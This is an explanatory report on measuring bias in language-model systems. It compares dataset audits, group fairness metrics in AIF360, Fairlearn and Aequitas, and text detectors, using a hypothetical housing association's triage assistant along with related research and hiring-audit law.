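# Detecting bias in generated text in production, compared with dataset audits and subgroup fairness metrics

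## What can be checked for bias: data, decisions and text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now answer customers, sort requests and draft letters for many organisations. Such a system is biased if it serves some groups of people worse than others. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal outcomes for them, rooted in history and in differences of power. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, that should not make anyone fare worse. A group is the set of people who share one value of a protected attribute, such as women or people over 65.

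A team can check for bias in the data a system learns from, the decisions it makes about people, and the text it writes. Older tools cover the data and the decisions. AIF360 works mainly on labelled tables, while Fairlearn and Aequitas compare decisions across groups after they are made. Text can be checked with a detector, a program that reads one text and marks it biased or unbiased, usually with a score. A detector can run in production, while real people use the system. Checking only one of the three is risky because bias has several sources. Gallegos and colleagues trace it to the training data, the training procedure (which can amplify bias in the data), unrepresentative tests, and deployment in a setting the model wasn't designed for.

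### A housing association's assistant

A hypothetical housing association, a non-profit landlord, uses a language model to handle 50,000 tenant enquiries a day. The model marks each enquiry urgent or routine, which determines how soon a person looks at it, and drafts a reply. Most replies reach the tenant without a member of staff reading them first. Group A sends 40,000 of the daily enquiries and group B sends 10,000, where the groups can represent any split on a protected attribute. In both groups, one enquiry in twenty is truly urgent, such as no heating in January, a smell of gas or water coming through a ceiling.

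The volume is invented, but landlords already use AI for tasks like these. Marshall's *Artificial intelligence for housing management* describes landlords that use AI for the initial triage of residents' queries, and one, Magenta Living, that has set up an AI to write to residents in the organisation's tone of voice.

### Four forms of bias

Bias can be present in the training data before the assistant exists. Suppose the association trained the urgent-or-routine step on ten years of old enquiries, labelled by staff at the time. The office that served most of group B was short of repair crews, and its staff habitually labelled broken boilers "routine", while another office labelled them "urgent". As a result, two tenants who reported the same fault in the same cold week have different labels in the records. A model that fits those records well will reproduce this difference, and it will also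 score well on any test that treats the old labels as correct.

The assistant's own decisions can also be less accurate for one group than for another. On an ordinary day, group A sends 2,000 truly urgent enquiries, and the assistant marks 200 of them routine. Group B sends 500, and the assistant marks 125 routine, including one from a mother who wrote that the baby's room "smells funny since the engineer came". Group A has more missed cases, but the assistant misses only 10% of its urgent enquiries, compared with 25% of group B's, and a given tenant's risk depends on that share. Gallegos and colleagues write the general test as |M(A) − M(B)| ≤ ε, where M is a statistic computed for each group, here the share of urgent cases missed, and ε is the largest gap that the team will tolerate. The gap here is 0.15. The team has to choose both M and ε by judging what fairness requires in the case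 at hand.

Sometimes a single reply is enough to show bias. A tenant from group B reports black mould in a bedroom and is told: "Households from your community tend to keep the windows shut and cook a lot, so some condensation is to be expected." In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define stereotyping as language that presents members of a group as sharing a characteristic that sets them apart from other people, and that treats the characteristic as a mark of belonging to the group. A compliment can meet that definition: "Your community is so good at looking after its own that you will hardly need us." Gallegos and colleagues define stereotypes as generally negative, so a detector based on their definition might miss the compliment. Corvi and colleagues also describe erasure, which is language that ignores differences that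 matter. A polite reply telling a wheelchair user that the association "makes no exceptions" for anyone would be an example.

Bias in generated text is hardest to spot when each reply is acceptable on its own. For example, two tenants report a dripping tap. One receives the reply: "Good morning, Ms Hall. A plumber can come on Thursday between 9 and 11." The other receives: "Thank you for your enquiry. Information about repairs is available on our website." If tenants in group A mostly get the first kind of reply and tenants in group B mostly get the second, group B receives a worse service, but no single reply shows this.

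In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) measured differences of this kind by asking Rufus, Amazon's customer-service chatbot, shopping questions in several dialects of English. When they asked about a specific product in the form "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When they left out "is", as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69%). A rule-based program had converted the questions into dialect, so the result is only indirect evidence about people who speak those dialects.

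Bias may also appear in what a system recommends. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, by asking them to suggest five zip codes to home buyers in four US cities and varying the buyer's stated race. In every city, some models steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents and White buyers towards whiter ones, although a reader would find nothing to object to in a list of five zip codes.

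Tone is a weaker signal of bias. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), no model refused career advice to any of the identity groups tested, so an audit that counted refusals would have found no difference between them. Yet the average sentiment score of GPT-4's advice, a measure of its warmth, was 0.74 for older men born in the US and about 0.62 for younger men. These scores don't measure whether a gap of that size harms anyone.

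People may also write less warmly to recipients with Hispanic names, but the evidence is mixed. Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, emailed just over 1,000 US public housing authorities under names that suggested white, Black or Hispanic applicants. Officials were about 20 percentage points less likely to greet the Hispanic applicants by name. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 with about three times as many agencies in the comparison of white and Hispanic names, and found no difference in friendliness.

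### Harm by portrayal and harm by allocation

Gallegos and colleagues divide the resulting harms into two kinds. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a harmful way, such as by insulting it, stereotyping it or leaving it out. Allocational harm occurs when resources or opportunities are distributed unequally between groups. The mould reply causes representational harm, while the 125 missed emergencies cause allocational harm because those households wait longer for a repair. The skewed records reflect allocational harm that staff caused years ago, and training on those records perpetuates it.

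The dripping-tap replies fit neither heading well. Gallegos and colleagues put unequal system performance under representational harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats quality-of-service harm as a third kind, and Harvey and colleagues define it as occurring when a system does not work equally well for different people. The separate heading seems more useful here because the tenant who got the website link was neither insulted nor formally refused.

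A shortage of repair crews skewed the housing association's labels, which could happen without anyone thinking ill of group B. *Reflections and New Directions* also treats allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias, which is too strong a claim for this case. A team could remove every stereotype from the replies and still leave the 25% unchanged.

Corvi and colleagues distinguish a system's behaviour, which is the words it produces, from the harm those words do in the world, chiefly by reinforcing an unjust ranking of groups. A detector analyses only the words, so a count of flagged replies measures behaviour. Learning how the replies affected tenants' trust or willingness to report a fault would require a study of the tenants.

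### What is measured, and when

Each form of bias calls for a check with its own input.

| Check | What it takes as input | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the records | A table of people, with a group and a label for each | Before training, and again whenever the records change |
| Comparison of decisions | Predictions, true outcomes and the group of each person | After a batch, once the outcomes are known |
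| Text detector | One text | Inline, or asynchronously on logged text |
| Comparison of outputs | Pairs or streams of texts, with the group behind each | Before release on test pairs; asynchronously on live traffic |

An inline check finishes before the user sees the text, and an asynchronous check runs on the logged text afterwards. The pairs in the last row are counterfactual pairs, meaning two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, together with their outputs. Of the four checks, only the text detector works without data on who belongs to which group. A landlord that has never asked its tenants about their religion can therefore use it, but without that data, the detector's results cannot show whether one group gets worse replies.

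Fairness metrics and text detectors can both run on either live output or past cases, though people often speak of the metrics as retrospective and the detectors as real-time. AWS's *Schedule Bias Drift Monitoring Jobs* describes a set-up with which a customer of Amazon's cloud service can recompute group metrics on live predictions every hour. (Amazon has closed the product to new customers, but the same metrics can be computed without it.) Similarly, the association could run a text detector over every reply it sent last year as a retrospective audit, which is a measurement on a stored batch of past cases. The same detector could check tomorrow's replies inline.

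Delayed outcomes and small samples limit how quickly a group comparison can run. The association learns that an enquiry was urgent only when somebody visits the flat, perhaps days later, so an hourly miss rate would describe last week's enquiries. The share of each group's enquiries that the assistant marks urgent is available at once, but it doesn't measure how many urgent enquiries the assistant misses. Samples are also small over short periods. Group B's 500 urgent enquiries a day come to about 21 an hour, of which the assistant misses about five, so the hourly rate would vary considerably by chance. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* uses a two-day window as its example and warns that even this may contain too few cases for a robust estimate.

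Scanning generated text before the reader sees it delays the reply. In the synchronous mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service holds back each piece of a reply until the scan is complete. In *AI Insights*, guidance updated in March 2026, the UK government recommends both live checks and later analysis. Light classifiers check a sample of live traffic, with more false alarms in exchange for speed, and all outputs are logged so that patterns the classifiers miss can be analysed later. The government rates public-facing customer-service chatbots as high risk, and for that level it asks for counterfactual tests as well as real-time alerts. The tests are needed because a detector that checks one reply at a time, however fast, will miss bias that shows only when replies are compared.

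### Error rates, and who decides what is biased

Detectors make two kinds of mistakes, and a two-by-two table is enough to define the usual measures of them. Suppose a staff panel reads 1,000 replies and judges 20 biased, and a detector then classifies the same replies.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, in the panel's judgement | 16 | 4 | 20 |
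| Unbiased, in the panel's judgement | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that are biased (20 of 1,000, or 2%). The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of biased texts that the detector fails to flag (4 of 20, or 20%). Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that the detector flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased (16 of 65, or about 25%). The flag rate is the share of all texts that the detector flags, correctly or not (65 of 1,000, or 6.5%). Although the false positive rate is only 5%, about three in four flags are wrong because the 980 unbiased texts far outnumber the 20 biased ones.

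The same definitions apply to the urgent label, where a positive case is an enquiry that is actually urgent. The miss rates of 10% and 25% come from two such tables, one for each group.

Every figure in the detector's table depends on the panel's judgement, and panels differ. A second panel reading the same replies might decide that ten of the 49 false alarms were biased, all of them compliments of the "your community" sort. The same detector would then have a precision of 26 of 65, or 40%, and a miss rate of 4 of 30, or 13%.

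Disagreement like this is normal. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) surveys research in which conservative annotators were less likely than others to flag anti-Black slurs and more likely to label African American English as offensive. Asking the affected group does not produce a single answer either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that a simple split between insiders and outsiders misses the range of views inside each community. It would help the association to keep each reader's verdict along with the majority's, so that it can tell which replies readers disagreed on.

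A team checking generated text for bias can't leave the judgement to another language model either. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), three models labelled texts from four datasets that people had already labelled. The best predictor of how often the models agreed with the annotators was how much the annotators had disagreed among themselves, rather than their demographic group. The models did worst on the texts that had divided people most.

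## Auditing a dataset with AIF360

In the housing association's records, two tenants with the same broken boiler have different labels. An audit looks for differences like this before a model learns from them. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a free Python library that IBM researchers released in 2018, can run such an audit. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* traces bias in training data to prejudiced labels and to samples that over- or underrepresent some groups.

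### What the toolkit needs

Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, describe a workflow that starts from a table with one row per case. The user tells the library which column holds the protected attribute, which column holds the label, which label is favourable, and which group is privileged. A favourable label gives a person an advantage, such as getting a loan or not being arrested, and a privileged group is one with a historical advantage. For the association, each row is a past enquiry, "urgent" is the favourable label because it gets a tenant seen sooner, and group A is the privileged group.

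AIF360 can't check these choices. If a team named "routine" as the favourable label by mistake, the library would report that the records favour group B. According to AIF360's documentation, the basic dataset metrics accept only binary labels, so a landlord that grades enquiries as emergency, urgent or routine would have to merge two of the grades first.

The association mainly uses AIF360 to audit records, but the library can also evaluate classifiers and reduce bias. The first release had 71 metrics, many of which, such as the difference in miss rates between groups, compare a classifier's predictions with the true labels. It also had nine algorithms for reducing bias. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns, and others change the predictions afterwards, which a team can do even with a model it can't retrain. The AI Fairness 360 project page now lists 15 entries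 for such algorithms.

The newest version of AIF360, 0.6.1, dates from April 2024, and the Python package distributor Anaconda still listed it as the latest in June 2026. According to the release notes of AIF360 (2024), its main addition was FACTS, a method that looks for subgroups whose members would find it hardest to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Bellamy and colleagues wrote in 2018 that developers could add a class for unstructured data, such as text, alongside the one for tables. Neither the project page nor AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* lists any feature for text or language models.

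### The difference and the ratio

Suppose the association audits 10,000 past enquiries. Because they are all winter repair reports, staff marked a much larger share urgent than the one in twenty of today's enquiries that is truly urgent. Group A sent 6,000 of the reports, and staff marked 1,800 (30%) urgent. Group B sent 4,000, and staff marked 800 (20%) urgent.

Statistical parity difference is the favourable rate in the unprivileged group minus the rate in the privileged group:

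P(urgent | B) − P(urgent | A) = 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10

Zero means equal rates, and a negative number means that the privileged group does better. The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates:

P(urgent | B) / P(urgent | A) = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The two measures can give different impressions of the same gap. If staff had marked 90% of group A's enquiries urgent and 80% of group B's, the difference would still be −0.10, but the ratio would be 0.89. The ratio also depends on which label the team counts. Group A's rate of routine labels is 70% and group B's is 80%, and 70 divided by 80 is 0.875, which looks much milder than 0.67. Reporting both groups' rates along with either measure would help the association.

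A gap this large in 10,000 records is unlikely to be due to chance. If the enquiries are independent, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.017. With 100 records split in the same proportions, it would be about ±0.17, and the association couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from noise. Bellamy and colleagues had this problem when they tested their algorithms on three public datasets. Their fairness results were much less certain on the German Credit data, which has 1,000 records, than on US census data with 45,222.

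Neither measure shows whether the labels are wrong. Group B might live in newer buildings with fewer dangerous faults, in which case a lower urgent rate would be correct. The association has to look inside the gap to find out, for example by splitting the records by office:

| Records | Enquiries | Marked urgent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all offices | 6,000 | 1,800 | 30% |
| Group B, the office short of repair crews | 2,500 | 300 | 12% |
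| Group B, other offices | 1,500 | 500 | 33% |

The whole gap comes from one office. Bellamy and colleagues call this kind of search localisation and illustrate it with police stops in Connecticut, where the ratio of the search rate for Black and Hispanic drivers to the rate for white drivers was higher in Hartford County than elsewhere. AIF360 now includes a scan that searches for the subset of records with the most bias, which is useful when nobody suspects a particular office.

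AIF360 also has a metric called consistency, which compares each record's label with the labels of the most similar records (five by default). It seems well suited to the two boilers as long as the table has no column for the office. If it does, the records most similar to a broken boiler in the understaffed office may be other boilers from the same office, all marked routine, and consistency would be high even though the labels are wrong.

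### The four-fifths threshold

Many teams treat a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The metric borrows this threshold from US employment law, according to Data Responsibly, a research group's documentation of fairness metrics. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which a group's hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. According to the National Law Review, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must then show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

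The association's ratio of 0.67 is below the 0.8 threshold. To reach it, staff would have had to mark 960 of group B's enquiries urgent instead of 800. But the threshold has no special meaning for repairs. Dozens of households could still have waited in the cold at a ratio of 0.85, and the 0.67 could reflect a real difference in need.

The rule is losing its official standing in the US. In a June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil-rights law. The federal personnel office then removed references to them from its own regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a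 final rule for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Employers may still be liable for practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The rule never applied to teams outside US hiring, so they can still use 0.8 as a threshold for investigating, but they shouldn't present a ratio above it as proof of fairness.

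### Reweighing

Reweighing is one of AIF360's methods for changing the training data. It leaves every record and label as it is, but gives each record a weight, so that during training a mistake on a record with weight 1.3 counts as 1.3 mistakes. For a group g and a label y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. In the association's records, 40% of enquiries come from group B and 26% of all enquiries are urgent. If group and label were unrelated, 0.40 × 0.26 = 10.4% of the records would be urgent enquiries from group B. The actual share is 8%, so each urgent enquiry from group B gets a weight of 10.4 / 8 = 1.3.

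| Group and label | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, urgent | 1,800 | 1,560 | 0.87 |
| A, routine | 4,200 | 4,440 | 1.06 |
| B, urgent | 800 | 1,040 | 1.30 |
| B, routine | 3,200 | 2,960 | 0.93 |

With these weights, both groups have an urgent rate of 26%, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. Bellamy and colleagues give a real example using census records, where the favourable label is an income above $50,000. The difference between women's and men's rates of favourable labels was −0.1974 in the training records, and reweighing brought it close to 0. In held-out records, it went from −0.2021 to −0.0119. In their tests, classifiers trained on reweighed data also treated the groups more equally, with little loss of accuracy.

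However, reweighing doesn't correct any labels. Suppose an experienced surveyor rereads the 2,200 enquiries that the understaffed office marked routine and finds that 450 were urgent. In the reweighed data, all 450 are still labelled "routine", with a weight of 0.93, so a model would still learn to treat a broken boiler as routine. The weight of 1.3 also applies to group B's urgent enquiries from the other offices, which had no shortfall. Correcting the 450 labels would raise group B's urgent rate to 31%, slightly above group A's, and the model would learn from the correct labels. Reweighing makes more sense when the labels are right but the sample is skewed, or when checking the labels isn't feasible.

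### Why the audit doesn't carry over to generated replies

The association also wants to know whether its assistant writes biased replies, and AIF360 is much less help with that. A language model learns to write mostly from web pages, books and other text. A forum thread about damp flats, for example, has no row for each tenant and no favourable label, and there is often no way to tell which group its authors belong to. Without this information, the team can't calculate the rates that the difference and the ratio compare.

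The association probably couldn't run the audit even if the text came in a table, because it rents its model from a vendor, and vendors seldom let customers see the training data. The training data also doesn't fully determine what the assistant writes. After the model has learned from web text, the vendor trains it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. The association then adds its own instructions, and the assistant may look up documents before it replies. The mould reply about households that "keep the windows shut" could have come almost word for word from an old leaflet on damp that the assistant retrieved, which an audit of the training data would not find.

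In *LangFair*, which presents a toolkit for testing language models, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the metrics in AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas are "not tailored to the generative and context-dependent nature" of such models. They cite experiments in which the content of the prompt substantially influenced how often a model gave biased responses. But they note that the older metrics still work when a language model classifies cases, provided that the team can link each input to a group. AIF360 therefore suits the assistant's urgent-or-routine label but not its replies. For IBM's own products, *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* likewise lists text classification as the only generative task that the metric covers.

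A team can get around the limit by turning each text into a number first. Endemann (2024), in *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, suggests sentiment scores, for example, which AIF360 could then compare across groups. The association could label a reply "warm" if its score passes a threshold and calculate the share of warm replies that each group receives. Oracle's *Release Notes* describe a similar comparison in the company's own toolkit, which added metrics in March 2025 that measure whether a model's output is toxic more often when it is about one group than another. In both cases, another program has to score the text, and the comparison can be no better than those scores.

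### Where the audit still helps

Some parts of a system that writes text do depend on labelled tables. The clearest case is fine-tuning, in which a team trains an existing model further on its own examples. If the association fine-tunes its assistant on the 10,000 old enquiries, it can audit them and reread the 2,200 suspicious labels before the model learns from them.

An audit can also cover records that the assistant reads while it works. Suppose the tenant database has a "vulnerable household" flag, and the assistant offers an earlier visit to anyone who has it. If staff set the flag for 12% of group A's households and 6% of group B's, the disparate impact ratio is 0.5. Group B would be offered proportionally fewer early visits even if the model treated both groups the same, so retraining it would not help. The association would need to find out whether group B has a smaller share of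 vulnerable households or staff asked them less often.

The third use is auditing the texts that train a detector. The protected attribute here describes the people a text mentions, because the writer's group is often unknown, and the favourable label is "unbiased". Suppose a training set has 5,000 texts, and annotators labelled 700 of the 1,000 that mention group B as biased, along with 800 of the other 4,000. Then 30% of the texts that mention group B are labelled unbiased, compared with 80% of the rest, a difference of −0.50. A detector trained on these texts could learn to treat any mention of group B as a sign of bias and flag a harmless reply such as "The community centre on your estate has an Eid lunch on Friday."

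Reweighing suits this problem better than it suits the mislabelled boilers, because the labels here may all be correct. If bias were unrelated to mentions of group B, 700 of the 1,000 texts that mention group B would be unbiased. Only 300 are, so each of those gets a weight of 2.33. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related form of reweighting to train detectors on data in which some groups and labels are much more common than others. Reweighing doesn't add variety to the data, so if the 300 unbiased texts are all about festivals, the detector may still flag a harmless reply about prayer rooms.

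### How researchers audit text corpora

One way to find out what is in a large collection of text, called a corpus, is to have people read a sample. Majumdar and colleagues describe a study by Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) in which people judged the quality and offensiveness of a small subset of web text in many languages. Readers can notice things that no word list contains, but they can't read all of a large corpus. At one page a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, one person would need about 950 years to read 100 million pages. Majumdar and colleagues add that reading the text may expose people to psychologically harmful content.

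Word lists are much faster, and Hube and Fetahu (2018) used them to look for opinionated language in Wikipedia. But a list of slurs would miss the mould reply, which contains no offensive word, and flag a tenant's complaint that a neighbour had shouted one at her children. Longer phrases don't solve the problem. One of the datasets that Majumdar and colleagues use includes the complaint that "they think every black person is a criminal". The writer repeats the stereotype to object to it, and the dataset labels the post unbiased.

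To tell these cases apart, a program has to consider the whole text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a step towards this when they searched a sample of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, for sexual and hateful content. They combined short word sequences with trained classifiers, including one built on BERT, an early language model. Dodge and colleagues (2021) measured sentiment towards racial groups in C4, a cleaned-up corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and linked it to biased answers from a question-answering model. That link matters because a count of hateful pages doesn't by itself show what a model will learn from them.

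A corpus audit is therefore only as accurate as its detector. At the prevalence and error rates the staff panel found, a scan of 100 million pages would wrongly flag 4.9 million pages and miss 400,000 biased ones.

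## Comparing decisions across groups with Fairlearn and Aequitas

A model trained on accurate labels can still make more mistakes for one group, so correcting the records doesn't guarantee that the association's assistant treats both groups equally well. Fairlearn and Aequitas, free toolkits that date from 2018, compare a system's decisions across groups once the team knows what the right decisions were.

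### Fairlearn

Fairlearn started as a Microsoft project and became independent in 2021. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe a library for working out which groups a system may harm and how. It mostly covers allocational harm and quality-of-service harm, such as image software that makes more errors on women with darker skin, and neither category includes stereotypes in text.

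The main tool, MetricFrame, takes a metric and three columns: the true outcome of each case, the system's prediction, and the person's group. According to Fairlearn's documentation, it computes the metric for the whole dataset (`overall`) and for each group (`by_group`). A team can supply its own metric, such as one that counts a missed gas leak as heavily as ten missed boiler faults.

The library also has functions for two common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity holds when the system gives every group the positive answer equally often:

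P(marked urgent | A) = P(marked urgent | B)

This is the same comparison as statistical parity in AIF360, with the assistant's predictions in place of the old staff labels. Equalized odds holds when the groups have the same recall and the same false positive rate:

P(marked urgent | truly urgent, A) = P(marked urgent | truly urgent, B)

P(marked urgent | truly routine, A) = P(marked urgent | truly routine, B)

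The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates. For the equalized odds difference, Fairlearn computes the gaps in recall and false positive rate and returns the larger by default.

Developers still maintain Fairlearn. Its newest version, 0.14.0, is dated 7 June 2026 in the piwheels package listing *fairlearn*, more than two years after AIF360's last release.

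### Aequitas

Researchers at the University of Chicago built Aequitas for public agencies as well as data scientists, with a web version for people who don't program. The user uploads predictions and true outcomes and picks a reference group (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018, *Aequitas*). Aequitas computes several error rates for each group and divides each by the reference group's rate. A ratio counts as fair if it lies between τ and 1/τ, where the user chooses τ. Setting τ to 0.8, based on the four-fifths threshold, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.25.

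The choice of reference group can change the result. Suppose three groups have miss rates of 15%, 18% and 22%, and the 18% group is the largest. If the team uses the largest group as the reference, the ratios are 0.83, 1 and 1.22, all inside the band. If it uses the group with the lowest rate, the last ratio is 1.47, which is outside it.

Saleiro and colleagues found that users struggled to choose among so many metrics, so they drew up a decision tree. Its main question is whether a positive decision helps or hurts the person. If it hurts, as with an inspection that may end in a fine, the team should look mainly at false positives. If it helps, the team should look at the people the system missed, using either the miss rate or the false omission rate (the share of people marked negative who were actually positive).

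One of their case studies shows how hard these ratios can be to interpret. A model ranked about 400,000 people who had repeatedly been through a US city's criminal justice system, and the 150 at highest risk of returning would get help. African Americans had the apparent advantage of being twice as likely as white people to be among the 150, but their false omission rate was also higher, at 5.6% compared with 3.5%. Saleiro and colleagues counted this ratio of 1.6 as bias against African Americans.

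The model had little influence on that ratio, which reflects a difference in risk between the groups much more than a difference in the model's accuracy. About 50 of the 150 places went to African Americans, from a group of roughly 90,000, so the 5.6% is almost exactly the share of the whole group who returned. The ratio would have been about 1.6 even if the city had helped nobody.

A ratio also doesn't show how high the rates are. In another case study, a model predicted which patients of an HIV clinic would drop out of care. Its false omission rate was 8.9% for men and 5.7% for women. Rules that imitated a clinician's judgement had rates of 10% and 6.4%. The model had lower rates for both sexes, but the ratio of men's rate to women's was 1.56 in both cases. The association should likewise audit its staff's triage before it decides whether the assistant has made things worse.

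### An audit of the urgent label

Suppose the association reviews 1,000 winter repair reports from each group after engineers have visited every flat. In each group, 300 reports turn out to have been urgent. As in the old winter records, emergencies are more common than usual, and the assistant's miss rates also differ from those on an ordinary day.

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
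| Truly urgent | 300 | 300 | |
| Truly urgent and marked urgent | 255 | 210 | |
| Truly routine but marked urgent | 70 | 70 | |
| Selection rate (share of all reports marked urgent) | 32.5% | 28% | 0.86 |
| Miss rate | 15% | 30% | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| False omission rate | 6.7% | 12.5% | 1.9 |

The selection rates pass the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.86, but the miss rates fail it because a group B household with an emergency is twice as likely as a group A household to end up in the routine queue. In Fairlearn, the demographic parity difference would be 0.045 and the equalized odds difference would be 0.15.

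The selection rate hides the problem partly because it counts false alarms. Each group has 70, which brings the two totals closer together. The association could make the selection rates equal by marking another 45 of group B's routine reports urgent. This would satisfy demographic parity, but the assistant would still miss the same 90 emergencies.

Measuring the same errors by recall instead of miss rate can also turn a fail into a pass. Group B's recall is 70% and group A's is 85%, a ratio of 0.82, which is inside the band from 0.8 to 1.25. Their miss rates are 30% and 15%, a ratio of 2.0, which is outside it. An urgent visit helps the tenant, so under Saleiro and colleagues' advice the misses are the errors to compare. The miss rate is also informative here, unlike in the case with 150 places, because the assistant can mark as many reports urgent as it needs to.

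Chance also affects these metrics. Since version 0.10.0, Fairlearn has been able to estimate its effect by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the reviewed cases, with repeats allowed, and computing the metric on each. For the association, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.8 for the miss-rate ratio. This is entirely outside the band, so the ratio clearly fails. The interval for the selection ratio is about 0.75 to 0.98, which is partly outside the band, so that ratio could have passed by chance.

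The two metrics can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose only 200 of group B's 1,000 reports were truly urgent, and the assistant missed 15% of urgent reports and raised false alarms on 10% of the others in both groups. It would mark 250 of group B's reports urgent, a selection rate of 25%, and the ratio would be 0.77. The assistant would fail the four-fifths test despite its equal error rates. Precision would also differ, at 68% for group B and 78% for group A. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017), whose results Saleiro and colleagues summarise, proved that when the true rates differ between groups, an imperfect system can't have both equal precision and equal rates of missed reports and false alarms.

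If the assistant gives each report an urgency score, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer can reduce the gap in misses by choosing a separate cut-off for each group, so that a lower score is enough to mark a group B report urgent. The assistant would then treat two identical messages differently because of the senders' group, which discrimination law may forbid. Reading the 90 missed reports first seems wiser. If many of them describe gas as a "funny smell", better instructions could help tenants in both groups.

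### A law based on selection rates

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Under the city's rule for applying the law, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate, comparing categories by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median.

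The rule's own example shows that combining sex and race can reveal a larger gap than either category does alone, but also that one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. Women have a ratio of 0.98 to men, and Native American applicants have a ratio of 0.85 to white applicants. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79 to white men. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, but the summary must still give the category's size and selection rate.

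The required calculation doesn't depend on whether the tool's decisions were correct. If the association followed the New York method in its audit, it would publish the 0.86 without computing the miss rates. The law also doesn't set a pass mark. According to Ogletree Deakins' *New York City releases new guidance on law*, the city has explained that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results.

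The law remains in force, though enforcement has been weak since it began in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of test calls about such tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

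*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of audits. It takes effect in October 2027. Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's bias tests as evidence. Illinois has banned AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026.

### Waiting for the true outcomes

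New York's ratio is available as soon as a tool has made its decisions, but the association can calculate miss rates only after engineers have visited. Missed emergencies are confirmed last because they are in the slower, routine queue. Suppose engineers visit urgent cases within two days and routine ones within six weeks. After one week, the association would have confirmed nearly all of the emergencies that the assistant found but few of those it missed, so the miss rate would look close to zero for both groups. The association therefore needs to finish the routine visits before running the audit. It would also have to send engineers to a random sample of the routine enquiries that would not otherwise lead to a visit.

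The audit also doesn't use any of the 2,000 replies. The mother who reported a funny smell in the baby's room appears as one row: truly urgent, marked routine, group B. The row would be the same if the reply to her had also blamed the smell on her community's cooking.

### Why free text doesn't fit

This kind of audit depends on there being few possible decisions. Each report is labeled either urgent or routine, so the association can count how many of each group's reports get each label. Counting replies the same way would put almost every reply in its own category. "A plumber can come on Thursday between 9 and 11" and "We've booked you in for Thursday morning" would count as different outcomes, although they offer the tenant much the same thing.

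A reply also has no true label. An engineer can confirm that a boiler was broken, but a question about a dripping tap has no single correct answer, since a short reply and a detailed one might both be good. The team therefore can't count misses or false alarms, so equalized odds has no meaning here.

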